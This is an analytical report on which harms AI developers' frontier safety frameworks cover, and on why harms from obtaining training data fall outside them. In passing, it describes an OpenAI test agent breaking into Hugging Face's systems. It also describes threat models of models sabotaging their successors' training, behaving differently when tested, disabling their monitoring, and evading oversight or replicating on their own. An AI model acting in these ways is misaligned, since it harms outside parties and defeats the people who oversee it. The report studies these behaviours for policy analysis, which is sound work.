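# Which Harms AI Developers' Safety Policies Cover, and Whether Harms from Obtaining Training Data Are Among Them

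## What is a safety policy, and what puts a harm within its scope?

An AI safety policy is a published document in which an AI developer sets out harms it guards against and the steps it takes to do so. These developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text, images and code and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks for a user. The best-known safety policies are the frontier safety frameworks, which deal with the gravest risks of a company's most capable models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies put their rules on everyday misuse elsewhere. If they have published anything about how they obtained their training data, it tends to be in papers that do not use the word "safety".

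### The documents and whom they bind

A developer may spread its commitments about harm over as many as nine kinds of document, though not every company publishes all of them.

| Document | What it deals with | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | The gravest risks of the most capable models | The company, by its own promise |
| Compliance framework | Similar risks, set out to meet a frontier AI law | The company, by law |
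| Usage policy | What customers may do with the models | Customers and users, by contract |
| Behaviour specification | How a model should act | The staff who train the model |
| System card | Test results and safeguards for a newly released model | Nobody: it is a report |
| Copyright policy | How the company treats protected works | The company |
| Privacy policy | What personal data the company collects, and why | The company, under data protection law |
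| Supplier code | Pay, conditions and conduct at contractors | Suppliers, by contract |
| Human rights policy | The company's general undertaking to respect human rights | The company, mostly by its own promise |

Frontier safety frameworks depend largely on companies holding themselves to their own commitments. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) as voluntary and relies mostly on internal measures to keep to it: an officer responsible for carrying out the policy, a board that approves changes to it, and a channel for staff to report breaches. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover the outcomes.

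OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The second version dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported that August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework after a new model, Astra, came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability.

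Developers began publishing compliance frameworks when the laws were introduced. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI warns that the older one may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning, which includes existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Anthropic addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. One of a company's documents can therefore cover a harm that another does not.

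A usage policy places duties on the customer. Anthropic's latest revision, in force from 12 November 2026, restricts deceptive political campaigns, election interference, weapons development and unauthorized surveillance, according to the Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). It also forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards the models, a rule Anthropic enforces mainly by ending the conversation. Such policies can cover many harms, but only those that customers cause, so they don't limit how the company gathers its data.

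Behaviour specifications are harder to classify as safety policies, because a model cannot make a promise. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its specification, the Model Spec, around five values, including minimizing harm. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI conceded at the time that its current models did not yet fully reflect the text. The specification is therefore best read as a target for training.

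Developers publish system cards when they release a model. These don't forbid anything either, but outsiders can use them to check whether a developer did the testing it promised elsewhere. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

### One model, from data to use

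Harm can arise as early as the first stage of building a model, when a company collects training data. Staff license archives from publishers, buy or download books, and run crawlers that copy web pages. In doing so, the company may copy protected works without permission, or collect the names, addresses and medical histories of people who never agreed to it.

A company, or more often a contractor, then pays data workers to label, write, rate or filter the material. They may work for low pay, and those who filter violent or sexual content may suffer psychological harm. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the material well. The order is not strict, since developers usually train on the large collection first and then refine the model on smaller sets that record data workers' judgements of its answers. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for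 frontier AI safety* (2023), these smaller sets have a disproportionately large influence on how a system behaves.

Testing comes next, and it can harm outsiders before the model is released. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools), the agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After release, harm can come from malicious users, people who steal the model, or the model's own mistakes in ordinary use.

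Some developers describe a shorter sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the development and deployment of a model into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company relies on a different mix of safeguards at each stage. Research means training, testing and using models in sealed-off computer environments. This division is reasonable for containing what a model might do, because there is nothing to contain until training starts. But by then the company has already collected the data for the first round of training, and data workers may have prepared it.

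An *output harm* is a harm that a model causes by what it says, makes or does, or that a user causes with it. A *data-sourcing harm* is a harm that someone causes in obtaining or preparing training data, whatever the model later does. Either kind can occur before or after a model's release. The attack on Hugging Face was an output harm although it happened during testing, and a company that gathers its users' conversations to train its next model may cause a data-sourcing harm long after releasing the current one. Some harms meet both definitions, such as when a data worker becomes ill from rating a model's violent answers. Pollution from the power station that supplies a data centre is a harm of training but meets neither definition, because it comes from neither the data nor the output.

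One act can lead to both a harm from obtaining data and a harm from a model's output. Suppose a company downloads a novel from a shadow library, an online collection of books or papers copied without permission, and puts it in the training set. If the copying wrongs the novelist, it does so at the moment of the download, even if the company never trains a model on the file. If a model trained on the novel then reproduces three pages of it for a user, that is a further harm. The company can stop this second harm with a filter that blocks long passages from known books, but the filter doesn't change how the company obtained the novel. Conversely, a company that paid for every book in its collection has dealt fairly with the sellers but may still release a model that recites the books.

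So a rule about training data does not necessarily address data-sourcing harm. The UK government advised developers to establish a legal basis for processing training data, and to understand any copyright considerations, before collecting it. It said this could reduce later risks, such as a system revealing personal information. It also recommended auditing datasets for material on weapons, private information, bias, abuse and misinformation, again mainly because of what a model trained on such material might do. It considered the people behind the data only in places, such as when it advised developers seeking more data on under-represented groups to use means that respect and empower them.

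### When a harm is in scope

A harm is in scope if the company names it in its safety policy, commits to assessing it, and must act if the assessment finds a problem. This test is more useful than checking whether the policy mentions the harm in passing.

Help with biological weapons is clearly within the scope of OpenAI's safety policy. The company names the danger and sets a threshold it calls High, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It evaluates its models against that threshold, and under the *Preparedness Framework* it does not deploy a model that reaches it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. By contrast, the UK government writes in its paper that where developers use human feedback, "the mental wellbeing of moderators may need to be considered". A company that adopted this sentence as its policy would name the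 harm but would not specify who must measure the moderators' wellbeing or what happens if it is poor.

Policies differ most on the last part of the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frontier safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all twelve included measures to limit dangerous uses of a deployed model, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, did neither. METR's count includes an older version of Anthropic's policy. In the newer version, Anthropic binds itself to publish Risk Reports, but it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it declines to commit on its own to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. A duty to publish an analysis is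 still a duty to act, but it is much weaker than a duty to stop, so calling a harm "in scope" means little without stating what the company must do about it.

A harm can fall outside a safety policy through express exclusion, silence or referral. An *express exclusion* identifies the harm and states that the policy does not apply to it. *Silence* means that the policy does not mention the harm. This is weak evidence of intent, because the policy's writers may have judged the harm unimportant, assumed that another department dealt with it, or not thought of it. A *referral* acknowledges the concern and points to another document. Anthropic includes referrals in its framework, writing that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns, and that separate documents will deal with legal requirements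 that go beyond the framework.

If a company refers "other concerns" to a second document, the three-part test has to be applied to that document too, and it may turn out that neither document covers a particular harm. A usage policy, for example, may well cover fraud or harassment by customers, but it cannot cover anything the company itself did while collecting data, because it does not bind the company in that respect.

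### How the frameworks came about

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. The policy's purpose partly explains its scope. Anthropic (2026) later described it as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when it was written but could emerge quickly as models improved. It used if-then commitments, which require the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model passes a given level of capability. This approach suits dangers that grow with a model's abilities. But a company can copy a library or underpay a contractor's staff as easily while building a weak model as a strong one, so capability thresholds do not detect these harms.

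Before hosting a summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI used its reply to announce the Preparedness Framework. To help readers judge the replies, the government published a paper on emerging processes, in which it offered nine practices and said explicitly that none was mandatory. The first was responsible capability scaling, the approach of Anthropic's policy. Many leading companies had already committed to the next six in July 2023. The government added two of its own, the prevention of misuse and "data input controls and audits", and put its advice on copyright and the legal basis for using data under the second of these. So at least one government was already treating data collection as a proper subject for a safety policy, though mostly to make outputs safer.

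The commitments made the following spring left this subject out. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a further summit in France. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls for frameworks "focused on severe risks" and for thresholds at which severe risks "posed by a model or system" would be intolerable. It defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe", so each company had to decide for itself how bad a harm must be to count as severe. It expressly excludes models below the frontier, but does not mention copyright, the privacy of people in the training data, or data workers.

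Those matters could be read into the commitments, but the wording gives little support for doing so. The companies undertook to assess risks across the whole life of a model, including before and during training where appropriate, and to consider the context in which they develop it. Yet the risks in question are still those posed by the model or system. When a company copies a book without permission, the company does the harm, and the model may not exist yet.

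Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later, and by December 2025 METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act also call on frontier developers to publish such frameworks, and each sets its own threshold for how serious a harm must be to fall within scope. The companies' thresholds differ too. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Cohere and NVIDIA emphasize risks specific to particular fields of use and do not limit their frameworks to catastrophic risks.

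## Which harms do the frontier safety frameworks cover?

The frontier safety frameworks of the largest American developers cover a short list of dangers. Most are ways a very capable model could help someone attack many people or could escape human control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all include chemical and biological weapons, and all are concerned that AI research could speed up faster than people can manage. They differ on whether to cover manipulation, nuclear weapons and fraud, and on how severe a harm must be to count.

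Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The latest known versions of that framework and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. Anthropic's policy is a few months newer, and OpenAI's is a year older.

| Developer and version | Risk areas | How severe a harm must be | Where other harms go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Thresholds include known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "Catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for example existential threats or the destabilization of global systems; no number | The usage policy and research on societal impacts |
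| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement; five further areas under research | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | The company's other safety work; for persuasion, the Model Spec, product rules and misuse investigations |
| Google, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Severe", with a lower level called "significant"; no number | Practices under Google's AI Principles |
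| Meta, version 2, 7 April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible; no number | Wider AI governance practices |

A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### The severity line

Of the four companies, only OpenAI sets a numerical threshold for the harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This excludes events that most people would call disasters, such as a cyber attack that closes a country's hospitals for a week, kills forty people and costs $3 billion. The threshold may not apply in OpenAI's compliance framework.

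OpenAI uses the severity line to decide which dangers to list, then tests models against capability thresholds without estimating a death toll for each model. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon reaches the High threshold, regardless of how many people any particular attack would be likely to kill.

Anthropic leaves more to judgement than OpenAI does, and its examples of catastrophic risk suggest a higher threshold. But it is more concrete about novel chemical and biological weapons, which it says must have the potential to cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.

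Meta defines catastrophic outcomes as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful impacts on humanity", but the outcomes it lists can be much smaller. They include significant financial loss to individuals or organizations from large-scale fraud and scams, and the spread of known medium-impact chemical or biological weapons. If criminals used AI to run investment scams that cost victims $5 billion, for example, the harm could fall within Meta's list but would be far below OpenAI's threshold. The listed outcomes are therefore a better guide to a framework's scope than the word "catastrophic".

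Google has used two capability levels since April 2026. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level when, without safeguards, it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It reaches a Tracked Capability Level when the harm could be significant but not severe. Google has set Tracked levels for weapons and for misaligned models, and it applies lighter versions of its safeguards at those levels. These levels cover some harms that other companies' severity thresholds might exclude. However, Google does not say how it distinguishes significant harm from severe harm, so outsiders cannot tell which category a particular attack would fall into.

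### Weapons and cyber attacks

The companies have similar worries about chemical and biological weapons, namely that a model could help people with little training make a known weapon, and that it could help experts make a new one. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds divide the danger in much the same way, although a model also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without a human. Meta adds a case in between, in which skilled people with good resources produce a known weapon of high impact.

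These thresholds count only the help that AI adds to what people could already do, and the companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google compares against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that only matched those 2023 models would add nothing by Anthropic's measure but might add a lot by OpenAI's.

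OpenAI's High threshold for cyber attacks covers models that automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or that automate finding and exploiting flaws useful to attackers. Its Critical threshold covers models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold. Google has a single cyber threshold, for models that help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

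Meta explains most fully how it gets from a harm to a duty to act. It starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as an AI system finding and exploiting serious flaws in popular software and causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. It then writes a threat scenario in which the system finds and exploits, at much lower cost, flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more. Next, it works out which abilities a model would need to carry it out and tests for them.

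The first tests are simple hacking puzzles. If a model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category within ten attempts, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and requires no specific safeguards against it. A model that reaches 75% in at least one category receives a provisional rating of high and moves on to realistic tests. If it produces a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software, the high rating stands, and Meta may deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta names the harm, assesses it and must act on the result, so the harm is in scope.

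### Losing control of AI

The companies also include dangers other than specific injuries. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Sabotage counts if it makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, even if it hurts no one immediately. Anthropic thinks that in the near term this danger is greatest inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence used to judge their safety.

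Meta likewise looks at failures of control instead of listing their consequences, many of which it thinks nobody can reasonably foresee. The two failures it names are losing the ability to evaluate a model before deploying it and losing the ability to monitor a model in operation. A model might cause the first by recognizing that it was being tested and behaving differently, or the second by disabling its monitoring software. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

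The frameworks therefore cover more than harms with identifiable victims. A company may also include a condition that it thinks would make disaster much more likely. This makes it harder to justify excluding a harm solely because it is indirect, though the companies still care about these conditions because of what powerful models might later do.

Automated AI research is the clearest example of a capability that the frameworks cover even though it is not itself a harm. The companies fear that faster research would lead to new dangers before anyone had prepared for them. They measure the acceleration differently. OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at either a superhuman research agent or AI that, for several months, produces new model generations in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

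Anthropic would treat the threshold as met if progress doubled and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason, or if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic uses "double" to mean two years of progress in one year. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years produce a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling progress would require an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

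Google has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, but it doesn't specify a multiple. A higher threshold covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google also tracks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

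A company's duties under one framework can vary by type of harm. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving specific protections if a model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include software that blocks dangerous requests and controls on who may be exempt from it. For misaligned systems, Anthropic plans to describe their capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It separately recommends that developers make a strong argument that such systems will not carry out sabotage, and it expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it.

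Some dangers are only partly in scope. OpenAI has five Research Categories: acting for long periods without direction, performing differently in tests, replicating and surviving independently, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. It has not yet set thresholds for these as it has for its tracked dangers. It generally commits to studying them, developing tests and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. If a model already has High or Critical capabilities in a tracked area, evidence that it undermines safeguards can still affect what OpenAI must do.

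Meta similarly lists "emerging" outcomes that it has not included because its tests for them are too immature. Examples are nuclear and radiological risks, the use of AI to direct swarms of drones or other machines to injure people, and the gradual loss of human oversight as people become dependent on AI and their own skills decline.

### What the companies say about other harms

All four companies say that they deal with further harms elsewhere, but some make it much easier than others to find out where. Anthropic names its usage policy, which readers can check for a particular harm. It also refers to research on societal impacts, but this is weaker because studying a harm doesn't oblige the company to act on the findings. Anthropic says it wants to keep its framework focused on its most central measures, rather than expand it "to address every obligation we face".

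Google says that its other responsibility practices, which follow its AI Principles, "address other risks in addition to the severe risks in scope". But a company can express concern about a harm in its principles without committing to assess it or act on it, so this reference alone does not show that any other harm is in scope in the sense used here.

Meta is vaguer, saying that its wider governance practices "address a broader set of risks beyond those in scope of this Framework" but not which document deals with which risk. It also acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will not meet its criteria for inclusion, for example because they unfold gradually or because people can partly repair them. Meta calls these harms serious and leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes".

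OpenAI says that its safety work addresses many harms below its severity threshold. It is more specific about persuasion, pointing readers to the Model Spec, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Readers can judge whether each of these is an adequate substitute for including persuasion in the framework.

Because of these limits, a model that passes is judged acceptable only with respect to the dangers each framework lists. Google considers the risk of further developing and deploying a model acceptable if the model reaches none of Google's capability levels. Meta considers a model rated moderate or lower safe to deploy broadly without specific safeguards against the listed threats. Both companies add that other considerations may lead them to take stricter measures. A model could pass every test for weapons, hacking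 and loss of control and still defame people or write discriminatory job advertisements.

### Frameworks with a different scope

METR found that Cohere and NVIDIA do not limit their frameworks to catastrophic risks. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside cyber attacks, weapons and manipulation. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, gives child sexual exploitation as an example of malicious use, and discriminatory outcomes and insecure code as examples of harm in ordinary use.

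These harms can count without causing mass casualties. For example, an employer might use a model to screen job applications, and the model might unlawfully reject thousands of people because of their race. Cohere and NVIDIA name this kind of harm, though nobody would die and the financial loss might be far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI specifies. Including it suggests that a framework need not be limited to catastrophes. But a wider framework does not necessarily protect people better, because a company can list more harms and do less about each.

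Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Naver have stayed closer to the usual list. The frameworks Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber operations. Microsoft's also covers advanced autonomy, and Amazon's also covers automated AI research. xAI's August 2025 framework and Naver's 2024 framework both divide the risks into misuse and loss of control.

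A company whose framework omits child sexual exploitation or discrimination may still forbid it in its usage policy or train its models to refuse such requests. But a harm that the framework omits does not trigger its tests, internal reviews or conditions on deployment.

### How the scope has changed

Companies have added harms to their frameworks and removed them several times. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which OpenAI published in December 2023, included persuasion as a category. OpenAI removed this category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. Google added harmful manipulation five months later, in version 3.0 of its framework.

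Google and OpenAI were considering much the same danger. Google's threshold covers a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so can reasonably lead to further harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it young. It also thinks that such harm would develop more slowly than some others and that society could defend itself, so it does not recommend the most costly security measures. OpenAI's criteria favour harms that people feel at once or cannot repair. A slow change in public opinion fits badly with those criteria, even if it does great damage. The companies therefore disagree more about whether manipulation belongs in a framework built around sudden, measurable disasters than about whether it is harmful.

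OpenAI also demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a Research Category in April 2025, arguing that the crucial information is classified, that materials such as uranium are hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It expected nuclear dangers to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and said it would give research on them priority. Meta lists both as emerging risks because it thinks the main obstacle is access to materials, not expert knowledge. Google still includes both in its main framework. A company can therefore leave an extremely severe danger out of its main categories because it cannot test for it or doubts that AI adds much to it.

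OpenAI also divided the model autonomy category in the same revision. It made self-improvement a separate tracked danger, and made acting without direction over long periods and independent replication subjects for research. OpenAI said the threat models for the last two were not yet mature enough for full tracking.

Anthropic has mostly adjusted its thresholds within a few broad areas. According to its version history, in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into two, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The two weapons thresholds in the July 2026 version cover only chemical and biological weapons, although Anthropic also lists weapons development among the fields in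 which it worries about automated research. For now, it evaluates the danger from automated research only in the field of AI research.

Meta's April 2026 revision of its framework covers more harms, but it also gives Meta more explicit room to proceed with models rated high or critical once its safeguards are in place. The revision added loss of control to the cyber and weapons risks in the original framework of February 2025. It also widened the main test for a high or critical rating. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a threat, but now it is generally enough that the model would "substantially contribute" to one, so more models could reach these ratings. Meta also changed the response to a critical rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

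Google widened its framework in a different way that month by introducing the lower Tracked Capability Levels, which extend assessment to less severe cases of the dangers the framework already covered. It also merged misalignment, previously an exploratory area, with AI research and set out how it would decide whether the risk was acceptable.

The harms OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers may change, because the company is rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In August 2026, OpenAI described stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards and stricter controls during model training. Constantin reported that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. These changes concern how OpenAI controls dangerous models, and neither report mentions a change to the list of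 harms.

The rewrite has apparently taken longer than OpenAI planned. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. But when it announced that Astra had reached one, it still linked to its post about the 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs, but didn't say whether this would be part of the rewritten Preparedness Framework. No replacement appears to have been public by 18 November, when OpenAI published an overview of its safeguards. The 2025 version therefore remains the latest known statement of which severe harms the company tracks.

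## Do the frameworks exclude harms from obtaining data, and by what rule?

None of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta covers harms from obtaining data, but none expressly excludes them. The companies choose which dangers to include by considering what a very capable model could do or help someone do. A company can copy books or mistreat data workers without such a model, so this approach leaves these harms out before anyone considers how serious they are.

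### What the texts contain

A search for seven terms found very little in the current texts, meaning the versions described above and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, consent, labour | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
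| Intellectual property | Grounds for redaction or confidentiality | Grounds for redaction | Absent | Absent | Something attackers might steal |
| Privacy | Grounds for redaction | Part of security controls | Part of a security programme | Absent | A field some reviewers work in |
| Contractor | Insiders to restrict | Absent | Insiders to screen and train | Absent | Absent |
| Training data | Something to check against the company's constitution | Something to filter for dangerous knowledge | An asset to protect | Something to check for tampering | Absent |

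"Labor", in the American spelling, occurs only inside words such as "laboratory" and "collaboration".

When the companies mention intellectual property, they mostly mean their own. Anthropic may redact its intellectual property from published Risk Reports, and OpenAI may redact test results to protect its own. Meta considers other companies' intellectual property only as something criminals might steal with the help of AI. The frameworks mention contractors only as possible threats to the developer. For instance, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced systems prevent employees and contractors from bypassing an internal usage policy.

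The companies pay more attention to protecting, checking and filtering training data than to harms from obtaining it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists training data among the critical assets the company must protect from unauthorized access, along with customer data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Google may review training data for signs of tampering. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mentions filtering it to keep a model from learning specific dangerous knowledge.

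Anthropic's plan comes closest to a check on how the company itself handles data. Once its models can automate AI research, Anthropic intends to log all critical development activities and use AI to analyse the logs for problems, including security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training data that conflicts with its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The logs might well record a download from a shadow library, but Anthropic does not list unlawful copying among the problems it will look for.

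A few passages are broad enough that they could be read, at a stretch, to include harms from obtaining data. Anthropic says its Risk Reports cover the risks of its "models and actions", and collecting data is an action, but the reports only have to assess catastrophic risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not cover harms from obtaining training data. It covers severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of OpenAI's most advanced models, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Collecting data is arguably part of development, and copying millions of books might cost publishers that much, but the loss would come from the company's copying rather than from anything a model did. OpenAI also applies the definition to only four categories of risk: cyber attacks, weapons, harmful manipulation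 and loss of control. The framework sets out no assessment of data collection and no duty to act on one.

Meta is preparing a reporting procedure that will protect employees who "decline to engage in unlawful conduct". If downloading a collection of pirated books were unlawful, the procedure might protect the job of an engineer who refused to do it, but it wouldn't stop Meta from asking a colleague instead.

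The companies' silence on data-sourcing harms is hard to interpret. OpenAI says that it leaves out persuasion, and Meta says that it leaves out catastrophes that unfold gradually, but neither says that it leaves out these harms. Google cites the British government's 2023 paper on emerging safety processes as part of the discussion that informed its framework, so it had at least one source that treated data collection as part of safety. But that paper puts its advice on data collection under a separate practice from capability scaling, on which these frameworks are based.

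### How the companies choose risks

OpenAI starts with a frontier capability, meaning something its most advanced models can do or might soon be able to do. It tracks the capability closely if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can test models for abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
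- *Severe*: a plausible scenario would cause harm above OpenAI's severity threshold.
- *Net new*: people could not achieve the same outcome, at the same scale or cost or with the same attackers, using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the severe harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to repair it.

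According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), these criteria identify capabilities that the company should prepare for in advance. That purpose does not suit established practices that may already be causing harm, such as copying books without permission.

OpenAI's Research Categories can include some capabilities that fail one of the criteria, but a company's decision to download a library is not a capability of its model.

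Meta uses four similar criteria. It considers risks that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It has no separate criterion for measurability, but a risk counts as plausible only if Meta can define at least one threat scenario that it can simulate. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework partly informed its own criteria.

Two of Meta's definitions narrow the scope further. Meta defines a catastrophic outcome as one that could plausibly be a "direct result of access to Frontier AI". Harm to authors from Meta copying their books would not result from anyone's access to a model. Meta also says its framework covers risks from development, but it defines development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating models. Read literally, this definition leaves out obtaining the initial training data. It is probably the closest any of the four frameworks comes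 to excluding data collection, although Meta does not present it as an exclusion.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all four companies, describes much the same approach in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The report identifies four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. The model must add to the danger from existing tools, and the harm must be severe and large in scale, have a credible path to occurring, and be either fast or potentially irreversible. Because the report surveys the members' practices, its agreement with them is not independent support for their criteria.

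The Frontier Model Forum explains the narrow selection by saying that many developers have general policies for managing a broad range of risks, and that frameworks add further scrutiny where those policies may be inadequate. This explanation, like the companies' references to their other practices, does not show that the general policies deal with any particular harm.

Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. For example, if a certain cyber attack required a model to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, and avoid detection, a model would reach the threshold only if it could do all three.

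If this method were applied to harms from obtaining data, every model would meet the threshold. Google's staff can copy a library without a model having any abilities, so the minimal set of abilities is empty. No one could therefore learn anything about the copying by testing a model.

Google's rule for accepting risk has the same limitation. Google reasons that a model below all its capability levels should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the listed dangers. That is a reasonable inference about weapons or cyber attacks, but a model's abilities don't show whether Google obtained the training data fairly. Google says it considers a wide range of risks and keeps looking for new areas to include, but it looks for risks that could stem from its models.

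Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to state the criteria Anthropic used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. Each report must cover at least the threats connected with the policy's existing thresholds. The policy itself has no fixed list of criteria, so Anthropic could add a new threat without rewriting it, and readers have to check each report to learn the current criteria.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on both what a system can do and how people use it. A framework's thresholds can therefore depend on how a company behaves, but Anthropic's does so here only because that behaviour affects what an AI system could do.

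### Four harms under OpenAI's criteria

The table below applies OpenAI's criteria to four harms. The ratings are an original analysis, not OpenAI's, although OpenAI does track biological weapons.

| Criterion | A model helps someone make a biological weapon | A model recites a copyrighted book | A company copies books from a shadow library | A data worker suffers psychological injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
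| Plausible | Meets | Arguable | Fails | Arguable |
| Measurable | Meets | Arguable | Fails | Fails |
| Severe | Meets | Fails | Probably fails | Arguable |
| Net new | Meets | Probably fails | Fails | Fails |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Meets | Probably fails | Arguable | Arguable |

Biological weapons meet every criterion fairly easily. OpenAI can describe how a model might help a novice, and it tests models on five stages of making and using a weapon, from idea to release. An attack could cause thousands of irreversible deaths. One could dispute how much a particular model adds to the tools available in 2021, but OpenAI designed its High threshold to measure that.

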